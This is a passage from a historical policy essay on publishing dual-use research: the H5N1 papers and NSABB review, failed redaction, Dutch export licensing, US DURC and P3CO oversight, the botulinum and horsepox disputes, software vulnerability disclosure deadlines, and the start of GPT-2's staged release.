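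He complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the decision would affect them too. He also said that nobody from front-line surveillance was there to test the claim that surveillance would benefit. He called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard, because it ignored scientists who might copy the experiments without proper precautions. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against the Fouchier paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

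Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom Osterholm had written, replied on April 25. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said the NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and had no record of any comment from him. She named a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official as the experts on surveillance. She wrote that the board's own members were impartial specialists and that many of them had found the security briefing "thorough and helpful". Osterholm said he had recommended independent experts whom the NIH did not invite, but Patterson said the NIH had received no suggestions from him.

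Patterson's reply refutes the claim that officials surprised the members with the agenda, but it is weaker on conflicts of interest. Even impartial members can reach a lopsided view if everyone who explains the technical risk to them has a stake in the answer, and she did not name a disinterested outside expert on that risk. Two officials from large agencies are also a poor substitute for someone who collects samples from poultry markets.

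The most serious problem was that the board could not vote for redaction. Officials had already concluded that it was too difficult, so members had to choose between full publication and none, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The vote of 12 to 6 therefore does not show that twelve members thought full publication better than the redacted version they had all supported in the autumn, since some may only have preferred full publication to suppression. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism and "no agency was willing to take it on".

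Osterholm also warned that he expected the next paper to raise the same difficulties in a more serious form. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation that was not in his manuscript.

### Would the details do more good than harm?

Fouchier wanted the mutations published so that countries with H5N1 outbreaks could look for them. He argued that if surveillance teams found them, those countries should act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreak, with drugs and vaccines as a last resort. The WHO group added that the data could help with vaccine development. Collins accepted that the information had direct uses in surveillance, and the majority of the board thought it could guide decisions about vaccine stockpiles.

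The dissenters answered that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract people from the ones that mattered. They also doubted that existing surveillance could spot a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told Osterholm that the data would not fundamentally change practice in affected countries without major new resources. Even Kawaoka said looking for the traits that mutations produce was more important than looking for particular mutations. His remark supports such research, but it weakens the claim that surveillance teams urgently needed the exact list. The benefits were real but probably smaller and slower than supporters of publication implied.

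Fouchier thought that modifying H5N1 was far too hard to attract terrorists, who had "much, much easier" options, as he put it in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The Congressional Research Service agreed that repeating the work would take knowledge and skill that the papers didn't provide. This reasoning applies reasonably well to terrorists, but not to a government weapons programme or to the competent but careless laboratories that worried Osterholm. Osterholm reminded the board that H1N1 flu had returned in 1977 after 20 years' absence, an event that many virologists trace to a laboratory strain.

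The methods were not new, and both sides could also cite this in their favor. The Geneva participants concluded from it that redaction would hide little, since a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The other side could argue that if many laboratories already had the techniques, many could repeat the experiment once they knew exactly what to aim for.

Defenders of openness thought secrecy also harmed people. Patterson feared that countries at risk of an outbreak would see the United States as keeping vital health information from them. The opponents' best reply was that a journal can print a withheld method a year later but cannot recall one it has printed, and nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread between people. This favours delay when the risk is unclear, but not indefinite delay, because a natural pandemic could arrive while officials were still waiting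 for the data. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) still saw no consensus on how to oversee such research.

### Why redaction did not work

Under the board's redaction plan, the public would see the conclusions and people with a legitimate need would see the rest. Cutting the text was the easy part, and the Geneva participants had redacted versions in front of them, but nobody managed to arrange the restricted access.

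No organisation had a system for sending restricted findings to scientists around the world. The recipients would have included surveillance laboratories, vaccine developers and health ministries in many countries, all of which would have had to keep the details confidential. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, explained to a congressman that the government had not needed such a system because the board had never before recommended withholding information from a paper. Journals exist to distribute papers, and few were able or willing to give some readers details that they withheld from others.

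Nobody had agreed on who would qualify for access, either. The Geneva participants asked what the criteria should be and which organisation would apply them, but left both questions open. The Congressional Research Service also asked who would assess researchers who entered the field later, and who would punish a recipient who passed the details on. It was also unclear what a recipient could publish, since a paper that built on the restricted results might reveal them.

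Holdren wrote that export rules allowed the government to restrict some transfers of technical information abroad, but that officials had found serious legal and procedural obstacles to setting up selective sharing in time. US export law exempts "fundamental research", which scientists ordinarily publish and share. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The researchers might then need a licence to send their data abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory, which the law treats as an export. A funding agency that made such reviews a condition of its grants to catch a few dangerous papers could therefore bring much harmless work under export control. Several universities refused on principle to accept grants with such terms.

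Many people already knew about the work. The audience in Malta had heard the main result, and editors, referees, board members and the 22 participants in Geneva had read the manuscripts. Most of these people had good reason to be discreet, and hearing a result does not give someone the method. But results usually circulate before submission, as the Fink report had warned, and a government that wants to restrict a finding afterwards has no reliable way to learn who already has it.

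The review also came after the research was over. Fouchier had obtained his NIH funding several years earlier, and his laboratory, which US inspectors visited in February 2011, had satisfied Dutch and American rules on containment. The Dutch government had licensed the genetic modification, but the health minister told parliament that the assessment had not considered whether publishing the results was desirable. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch academy of sciences' 2007 code of conduct on biosecurity. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the code, said it was meant to make scientists think and could not be used to determine whether a given experiment was acceptable.

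According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH did not know that the results were dual-use until the authors submitted their manuscripts. By then the viruses existed, the authors needed their publications, and the board had only bad options left. The board concluded that institutions should deal with such problems early in a project, and a US policy released in March 2012 began to move the first check to the funding stage.

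These failures suggest that someone has to set up a channel for restricted access before the first paper that needs it arrives, not that restricted access can never work. Only 58 days passed between the announcement of the board's advice and the start of the Geneva meeting. Participants there said that nobody could build a suitable mechanism in the very short term, but that one might be needed in future. The board went further and urged the government to develop one quickly, because it expected findings "in the very near future" that should not be shared widely. The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles. The government's existing credentialing system for scientists who handle the most dangerous germs could have served as a model.

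The two journals drew opposite conclusions about redaction. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. Its editors then decided not to consider redacting key details from any future paper or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing sensitive details with those who needed them, but no general system followed. In 2025 Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop on computational biology that journals still lacked "a good general solution" and usually asked several experts about borderline papers.

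### The Dutch export licence

The dispute in the United States took the Dutch government by surprise. Many officials in The Hague wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but had no law that let them. They turned to export control, the only instrument that seemed available, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. European Union rules from 2009, intended to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, required a licence to export certain pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, or the related technical data. Because *Science* is an American journal, the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export.

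In her letter of February 17, 2012, the health minister explained that international agreements obliged the Netherlands to keep the means of making such weapons away from states, terrorists and lone attackers who might use them. In a licensing procedure, officials check that the stated end use is legitimate and can attach conditions. This works well for a shipment of virus to a named laboratory but poorly for a journal article, because everyone who reads the article is an end user.

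The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier relied on both exemptions. In mid-April he said he would send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he explained (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, 2012). A ministry spokeswoman said the exemption for basic research did not apply and that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. On April 19 Van Gerven, a member of parliament, proposed a motion asking the government to lift its ban on publication and export (*Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012).

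On April 23 the government brought together 30 experts in health, science, security and non-proliferation. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of both journals, and officials from countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. According to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the meeting was meant to inform the government, not to reach conclusions. Fouchier then gave way and applied for the licence under protest. The government granted it on April 27, citing the NSABB's favourable advice among its reasons.

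Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to overturn the licence requirement itself. On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports the court's view that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", which took the work beyond basic research. The judges also held that exceptions to the rules should be narrow and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

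By this reasoning, the better researchers explain the practical benefits of their work, the weaker their claim to the exemption becomes. Fouchier had called his work basic research but had also defended it as a help to surveillance and vaccine development, and the NSABB had asked for the paper to say more about those benefits.

Fouchier warned that hundreds of papers a year across the European Union would need permits if governments applied the ruling consistently. He also thought the list of pathogens made little sense. It omitted H7N9, a bird flu strain that had killed 43 people that year, so he could plan similar experiments on that strain without a licence. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, found it odd to apply rules written for tangible goods to a scientific manuscript.

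Erasmus appealed in November 2013, and the court of appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015. UNODA's slides date the judgment to June 22, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) dates it to July 15. The judges ruled only on procedure. They held that Erasmus had no grounds for complaint because it had received the licence it applied for, so the lower court should not have heard the case. They did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

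The Dutch government believed that the outcome vindicated it, although the judgment set aside the only ruling in its favour on the substance. Van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that researchers still needed to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying, which could delay a paper for years. The Dutch academy of sciences had recommended a permanent, independent commission to advise scientists on such questions. In October 2014 the government declined to create one, because it thought its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen also pointed to a gap in the rules. A Dutch scientist who publishes in a Dutch journal is not formally exporting anything, even though readers abroad may have the paper within minutes.

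## Review moves from the journal to the laboratory, 2012 to 2018

On March 29, 2012, as the NSABB began its second review of the bird flu papers, the US government directed its agencies to start looking for dangerous research before anyone wrote it up. Over the next six years it gave universities the same task, stopped funding some virus experiments, and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals. The new rules did little to settle the next two publication disputes, which concerned a toxin found in a sick baby and a virus that Canadian scientists built with a drug company's money.

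### Why review a project before it begins

While research is still a proposal, reviewers can ask for a different experiment, a milder strain or a better laboratory, or refuse funding. Once the manuscript is finished, they can only limit what is published and who can read it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, wanted people to anticipate the hazard before the work starts, partly because a public dispute over a finished paper draws attention to the hazard.

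Early review works only if reviewers can foresee the result. The bird flu teams had set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen the problem in their proposals. The danger was harder to foresee in the mousepox experiment of 2001, which was meant to find a way to control mouse populations. Lewis and colleagues note that another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work, but a funding official without that group's expertise would probably have approved it.

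### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required agencies to check all current and proposed unclassified life-science projects that they ran or funded. They looked for 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, the rebuilt 1918 influenza virus, Ebola, smallpox, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. If a project used one of these, officials asked whether they could reasonably expect the work to have any of seven effects. Five closely followed the Fink report's list: making the agent more harmful, disrupting immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason, helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection, making it more stable or easier to spread, and changing which hosts it infects. The other two were making a host population more susceptible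 to the agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the 15.

The Fink committee's list covered experiments on any germ, but the new policy covered only experiments on the 15 agents. Mousepox was not one of them, so the policy would not have covered the experiment that started the debate.

If a project also met the definition of DURC, the agency had to draw up a risk mitigation plan with the researchers or their institution. The plan could change the experiment, add safety measures, or require tests of whether existing drugs and vaccines worked against the result. It could also specify in advance what the researchers would publish, when and to whom. If none of this reduced the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or end funding.

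Redaction was the weakest of these options. The government still had no channel for distributing withheld details, and according to the policy's footnotes, restricting publication might trigger export control rules. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors almost always published such papers in full.

### Universities become the first reviewers

A university can observe its laboratories more closely than a funding agency, which sees only a proposal and an occasional progress report. In September 2014 the government therefore issued a second policy, *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), which took effect a year later. It used the same 15 agents and seven effects as the first.

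Each institution had to appoint an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who between them understood the science, biosafety, biosecurity and government policy. It could use an existing biosafety committee, a neighbouring university's committee or a commercial one. Members had to step aside from reviewing any project they worked on or had a direct financial interest in.

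| Step | Who takes it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report work with a listed agent and assess it for the seven effects | The scientist in charge | As soon as the work involves the agent |
| Decide whether any effect applies and whether the project is DURC | Review entity | None |
| Tell the funding agency about work that has a listed effect | Institution | 30 days after the review |
| Send a draft risk mitigation plan | Institution | 90 days after finding that the project is DURC |
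| Respond to the draft, then settle the final plan | Funding agency | 30 days to respond, 60 days to finish |
| Review the plan again | Review entity | At least once a year |

Research that the committee judged DURC was not supposed to go ahead until the agency had approved a plan. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision. They had to follow the plan whenever they communicated results, not only when they submitted a paper, so it could have covered a conference talk like Fouchier's in Malta.

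The penalties fell mainly on the institution. If it broke the rules, the government could suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other life-science research there. Other laboratories there could therefore lose their grants because one was careless, which gave universities a strong reason to take the policy seriously.

That threat was useless against an institution that took no federal money for life sciences. The government exempted such institutions and merely encouraged them to set up their own reviews. A US university that did take federal life-science money had to review all its work with the listed agents, even work that a company paid for. Foreign institutions had to comply only if US money supported their research with those agents.

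The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public whether to widen the scope. Of 18 comments on the question, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, according to OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects. The government kept the list because many institutions had never done such reviews, and promised to reconsider once they had some experience. It did not issue a replacement policy until 2024.

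Despite its gaps, the list was easy to apply. Few life scientists had thought about misuse, as Rappert noted, but they could tell whether a project involved anthrax without doing so. Deciding whether a project involved any of the seven effects took more judgement, and the policy gave that decision to a committee.

### The pause on funding

In June 2014 CDC staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed they had killed. The next month, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes both lapses in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cites such incidents as the reason the government reconsidered its support for gain-of-function research, although neither lapse involved publishing.

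On October 17, 2014, the US government (2014) stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Agency heads could exempt urgent research. The government asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily, because withholding new funds would not stop their work. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the decision "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, but it surprised many researchers and left them unsure what to do.

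The NIH identified 21 projects with experiments affected by the pause. Officials expected to have a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three years. Meanwhile, the NIH commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which the NSABB used in preparing its advice. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed more oversight. It wanted experts from several disciplines to review each project in that subset before anyone funded it. It also asked the government to consider extending oversight to work done in the United States or by US companies, regardless of who paid for it.

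### The P3CO framework

The health department (HHS) adopted the review in December 2017 but applied it only to research it was considering funding. The scheme is known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that probably spreads easily and uncontrollably among people and probably causes serious illness or death. A proposal needed review if an agency could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced to that level. Natural strains did not count, nor did viruses modified during surveillance or vaccine production.

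This definition didn't list specific germs, so a newly discovered virus could qualify. But the agency that wanted to fund the project had to predict how an altered virus would behave in people before anyone had made it. The agency also decided whether to refer the proposal to a group of experts at HHS.

The group applied eight criteria. The science had to be sound, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and the benefits had to justify the risks. The project had to be ethically justifiable, with no safer method that would work equally well. The laboratory had to be able to do the work safely, the funding had to allow continuing oversight, and the reviewers had to expect that the scientists would communicate the results responsibly. The group would advise against funding a proposal that failed any criterion, but the agency made the final decision.

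HHS's *Research Reviews* lists only four projects that went through this process before the framework ended. Two were bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted. The group approved them with changes, and the NIH released the money in 2019. The department reports that the group refused the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two, one referred in 2019 and the other in 2024. The NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

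GAO gives a different account of the 2019 referral. It reports that the group found the proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, and that the NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced pathogens. HHS has not published the review, which would show whether the reviewers stopped those experiments or would have allowed them.

Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, complained that HHS had approved enhanced-pathogen experiments without telling the public, naming the reviewers or releasing their reasoning. The NIH, by contrast, names the members of its ordinary grant review committees. Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that ordinary grant reviews could stay confidential, because a bad decision there mainly wastes money. A bad decision about a pandemic pathogen could harm people who never agreed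 to the risk, so they wanted the analysis and any dissenting views published before the experiments were funded.

HHS officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research. They also said that confidentiality protected applicants' ideas and let reviewers speak frankly. The threats are a good reason not to publish names, but they do not explain why the department withheld the reviewers' areas of expertise or its method of applying the criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits.

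The low number of referrals was also hard to interpret because HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". An expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear enough, but NIH's infectious disease institute, which made every referral GAO counted, had written extra guidance for its staff.

A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses, shows how much depended on such predictions. NIH officials said the project fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people, and the officials did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. Review before funding still had to be followed by monitoring. After a progress report described new hybrid viruses, the NIH added a condition that work on them must stop if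 they grew beyond a set amount.

The framework also did little to prevent another argument at the journal. Inglesby and Lipsitch pointed out that it never defined "responsible" communication, although the NIH normally requires grant holders to publish their results openly. An approved project could therefore produce a dangerous genetic sequence with no agreed plan for handling it.

### A toxin with its sequence withheld

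In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin, which it named type H, in a sample from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team reported that existing antitoxins did not work against type H. Reviewers at the funding stage could not have anticipated the finding, because it came from a patient's sample.

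Arnon asked to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal waived its usual rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database. The sequence was to stay secret until someone had developed an antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier life-science paper that had been redacted for security reasons, although editors had sometimes persuaded authors to drop details before publication.

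Many readers thought the government had made the decision. An editorial in the journal said a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for HHS that officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had also told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence kept secret, but later retracted the claim. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that Arnon had urged the editors to write in support of his decision, partly because anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law.

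Federal officials wanted the bacterium to test the nation's stockpiled antitoxin against it. The CDC first asked for the bacterium in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

Other specialists couldn't check the claim. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, said that with the gene, his laboratory could have made and tested the toxin. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School wanted at least part of the sequence so that diagnostic tests could detect the toxin in patients. Rummel says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. One of the journal's referees had agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but opposed publishing without it and suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything.

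In June 2015 scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that an existing antitoxin completely neutralised the toxin in mice and in cells, so the awaited countermeasure had apparently existed already. The supposed new type was a hybrid of two known ones, and they classed it as a variant of type A. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, the study's first author, told CIDRAP that the Californians might have used an older and less potent antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

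By then, FDA scientists had already published the sequence, in December 2014, after learning of the CDC's early results. They could not release Arnon's data, and Paul Keim, a former NSABB chair, noted that other researchers had to work out the sequence again.

The correction came 20 months after the first papers, and the missing sequence was only part of the reason. The decisive antitoxin test needed the bacterium, which California could have sent to the CDC years earlier without publishing anything. Keeping both the sequence and the bacterium from qualified laboratories did more damage than leaving the sequence out of a journal. The scientist who had made the claim also decided which of his rivals could test it.

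Keim thought the journal had been right to redact the sequence, but that other laboratories should have received it in confidence. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research hold the data, or that the restriction expire on a set date, so that authors couldn't use secrecy against competitors. Either would have helped here, because the journal's editors had expected Arnon to share the sequence with reputable scientists but had no arrangement to ensure it.

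### Horsepox finds a journal

On January 19, 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, and nobody had detected it in the wild since the 1980s, but it is related to smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that their work was dual-use research of concern (DURC) because the approach could also apply to smallpox. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) reports that Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work as a step towards a new smallpox vaccine.

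Private funding kept the project away from US agencies, and the rules had other gaps. The work took place at the University of Alberta in Canada, and horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered the re-creation of extinct agents only if they were on the list, so even an American university using NIH money could have built the virus without triggering a DURC review. The P3CO framework would not have covered it either, since a virus that does not infect people is not a potential pandemic pathogen.

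Noyce and Evans objected to suggestions that nobody had supervised them. They had informed the WHO, obtained their institution's approvals and commissioned a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They did more than most authors do, but less careful scientists might not have asked for the evaluation.

According to press reports, two other journals had rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it with the approval of its dual-use committee. An editor can keep a dangerous method out of one journal, but the researchers can submit it to another. Tonix had also announced its horsepox vaccine project in March 2017, ten months before the paper came out, so the editors could no longer keep the existence of the work secret.

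Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publishing the horsepox paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found a weak scientific case for a horsepox vaccine and an even weaker business case. Thiel (2018), who had handled the horsepox paper as academic editor, called the concern valid in *Synthetic viruses* but thought the paper had not greatly changed the likelihood that someone would bring smallpox back.

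The horsepox researchers made a similar argument, saying that talented scientists did not need a blueprint to use what was already in print. They also described horsepox as the largest virus anyone had yet assembled. Both statements can be true, because a first demonstration may teach experts little they could not have worked out. It still gives less expert readers evidence that the approach works, and Inglesby's objection was about lower hurdles rather than new possibilities.

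Noyce and Evans wanted governments to control dangerous pathogens rather than techniques, as Canada does by making it a crime to possess smallpox virus. Inglesby and Lipsitch proposed that journals consider an enhanced-pathogen paper only if it came with a published risk review, regardless of who had funded the work, and that biosafety and biosecurity experts also referee it. If every journal adopted this rule, authors could no longer avoid review by submitting elsewhere. But the proposal used the P3CO definition, so it would not have covered horsepox either.

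## Software disclosure rules and the first AI publication debates, 1988 to 2022

Software, unlike a biological virus, can usually be repaired, and computer security researchers built their publication rules around that fact. They tell the company that makes the software about a flaw, give it a fixed time to write a fix, and then publish. In 2019 OpenAI borrowed the idea when it held back a language model, and AI researchers began to debate whether rules for software suited their field.

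### From private reports to public deadlines

According to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since it opened in 1988. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, the centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, passes a report to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and arranges for the public to learn about the flaw later. In the older form of this practice, the vendor chose the disclosure date.

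Vendors with that power had little reason to hurry. Google's security researchers worked this way for more than a decade, and Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Researchers with similar complaints formed a full-disclosure movement, which wanted people to publish flaws even if no patch existed. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) notes that most people in the debate expected publication to cause more attacks. Supporters of full disclosure were counting on those attacks to make vendors act.

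The compromise was a fixed deadline, which gave vendors time to work in private but no longer let them control the publication date. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw, if the threat was especially serious or trivial, or if the fix meant changing an established technical standard. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw.

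Project Zero later set a deadline of 90 days, with 14 more if a patch was nearly ready, but only seven days if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists five exceptions in 12 years. The longest gave vendors 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. In November 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced a stricter policy for the team, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the period for flaws that Anthropic finds. Both changes were made because AI has sped up the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's change applies from 2027, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

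| Who publishes | Period | Time before publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | Since October 2000 | 45 days, with or without a patch |
| Project Zero | 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days if there is no patch; otherwise 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero | Since November 2026 | 90 days in every case; the team plans 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | From 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |

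### One report from receipt to advisory

Suppose a student finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over a home router, and the manufacturer doesn't answer email. The student asks CERT/CC for help through its web form. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff then try to verify the claim and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept this one, they try to reach the manufacturer, and the 45 days start from that first attempt.

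Suppose someone at the manufacturer responds in the second week. That person logs in to CERT/CC's online case system, reads the report and decides whether it is accurate. The manufacturer can ask for a later publication date, and CERT/CC sometimes agrees. On the agreed day, CERT/CC publishes an advisory called a Vulnerability Note and credits the student. The manufacturer or CERT/CC also files a record that gives the flaw a standard number, so that security staff can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds an entry.

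The router stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. If the flaw is in a part that the manufacturer bought from another company, the patch has to pass through both companies first. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, wanted to speed this up, so the team began to announce the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a flaw in macOS that the team reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Companies further down the chain learn from such an entry to expect a patch, while attackers learn very little because all complex software has flaws.

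### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the main claim of the full-disclosure movement. They combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate how publication changed the time vendors took to release a patch. Once a flaw was public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

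That is good evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors. A deadline instead relies on the threat of publication while the flaw is still private. The best figures on that threat come from Project Zero. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws counted (about 85%) within 90 days, and another 238 within the 14 extra days. The team published only 60 without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

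These numbers compare very well with the six-month waits of the earlier period, but the team had no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other people's reports.

### Whether attacks rise after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec, measured the harm using records from 11 million computers that ran its products. They started with malicious files that Symantec had already linked to known flaws and searched download histories for each file's earliest appearance. If a file had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw, they had found a zero-day attack, meaning an attack on a flaw that is not yet public.

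*Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* identified 18 software flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had used before the flaws were disclosed, including 11 not previously known to have been used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Dumitraș, a coauthor, calls the durations lower bounds because an attack may have begun before the first recorded file. Attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

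Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite this study. Secrecy had protected nobody from the attackers who already knew about these 18 flaws, but disclosure widened the attacks from a few selected targets to everyone who had not yet installed a patch.

Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the change of measure may account for part of the largest increases. It is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold increase. The sample also consists entirely of flaws that criminals or spies had already found, so it is weaker evidence about a flaw known only to an honest researcher.

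Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute later studied the effects of publishing exploit code, using 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. This does not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who studied how fast vendors write patches after a flaw becomes public. A flaw can become public without anyone publishing exploit code.

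The evidence therefore supports giving private notice with a deadline and withholding exploit code at least until a patch is out. This conclusion holds only if somebody can write a patch and most users will install it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld all but the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email, or fill social media with abuse. It called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for the software security practice.

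*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. Some signed a legal agreement to get the model itself, and others used it through a secure interface. OpenAI found that negotiating these arrangements took a lot of work.

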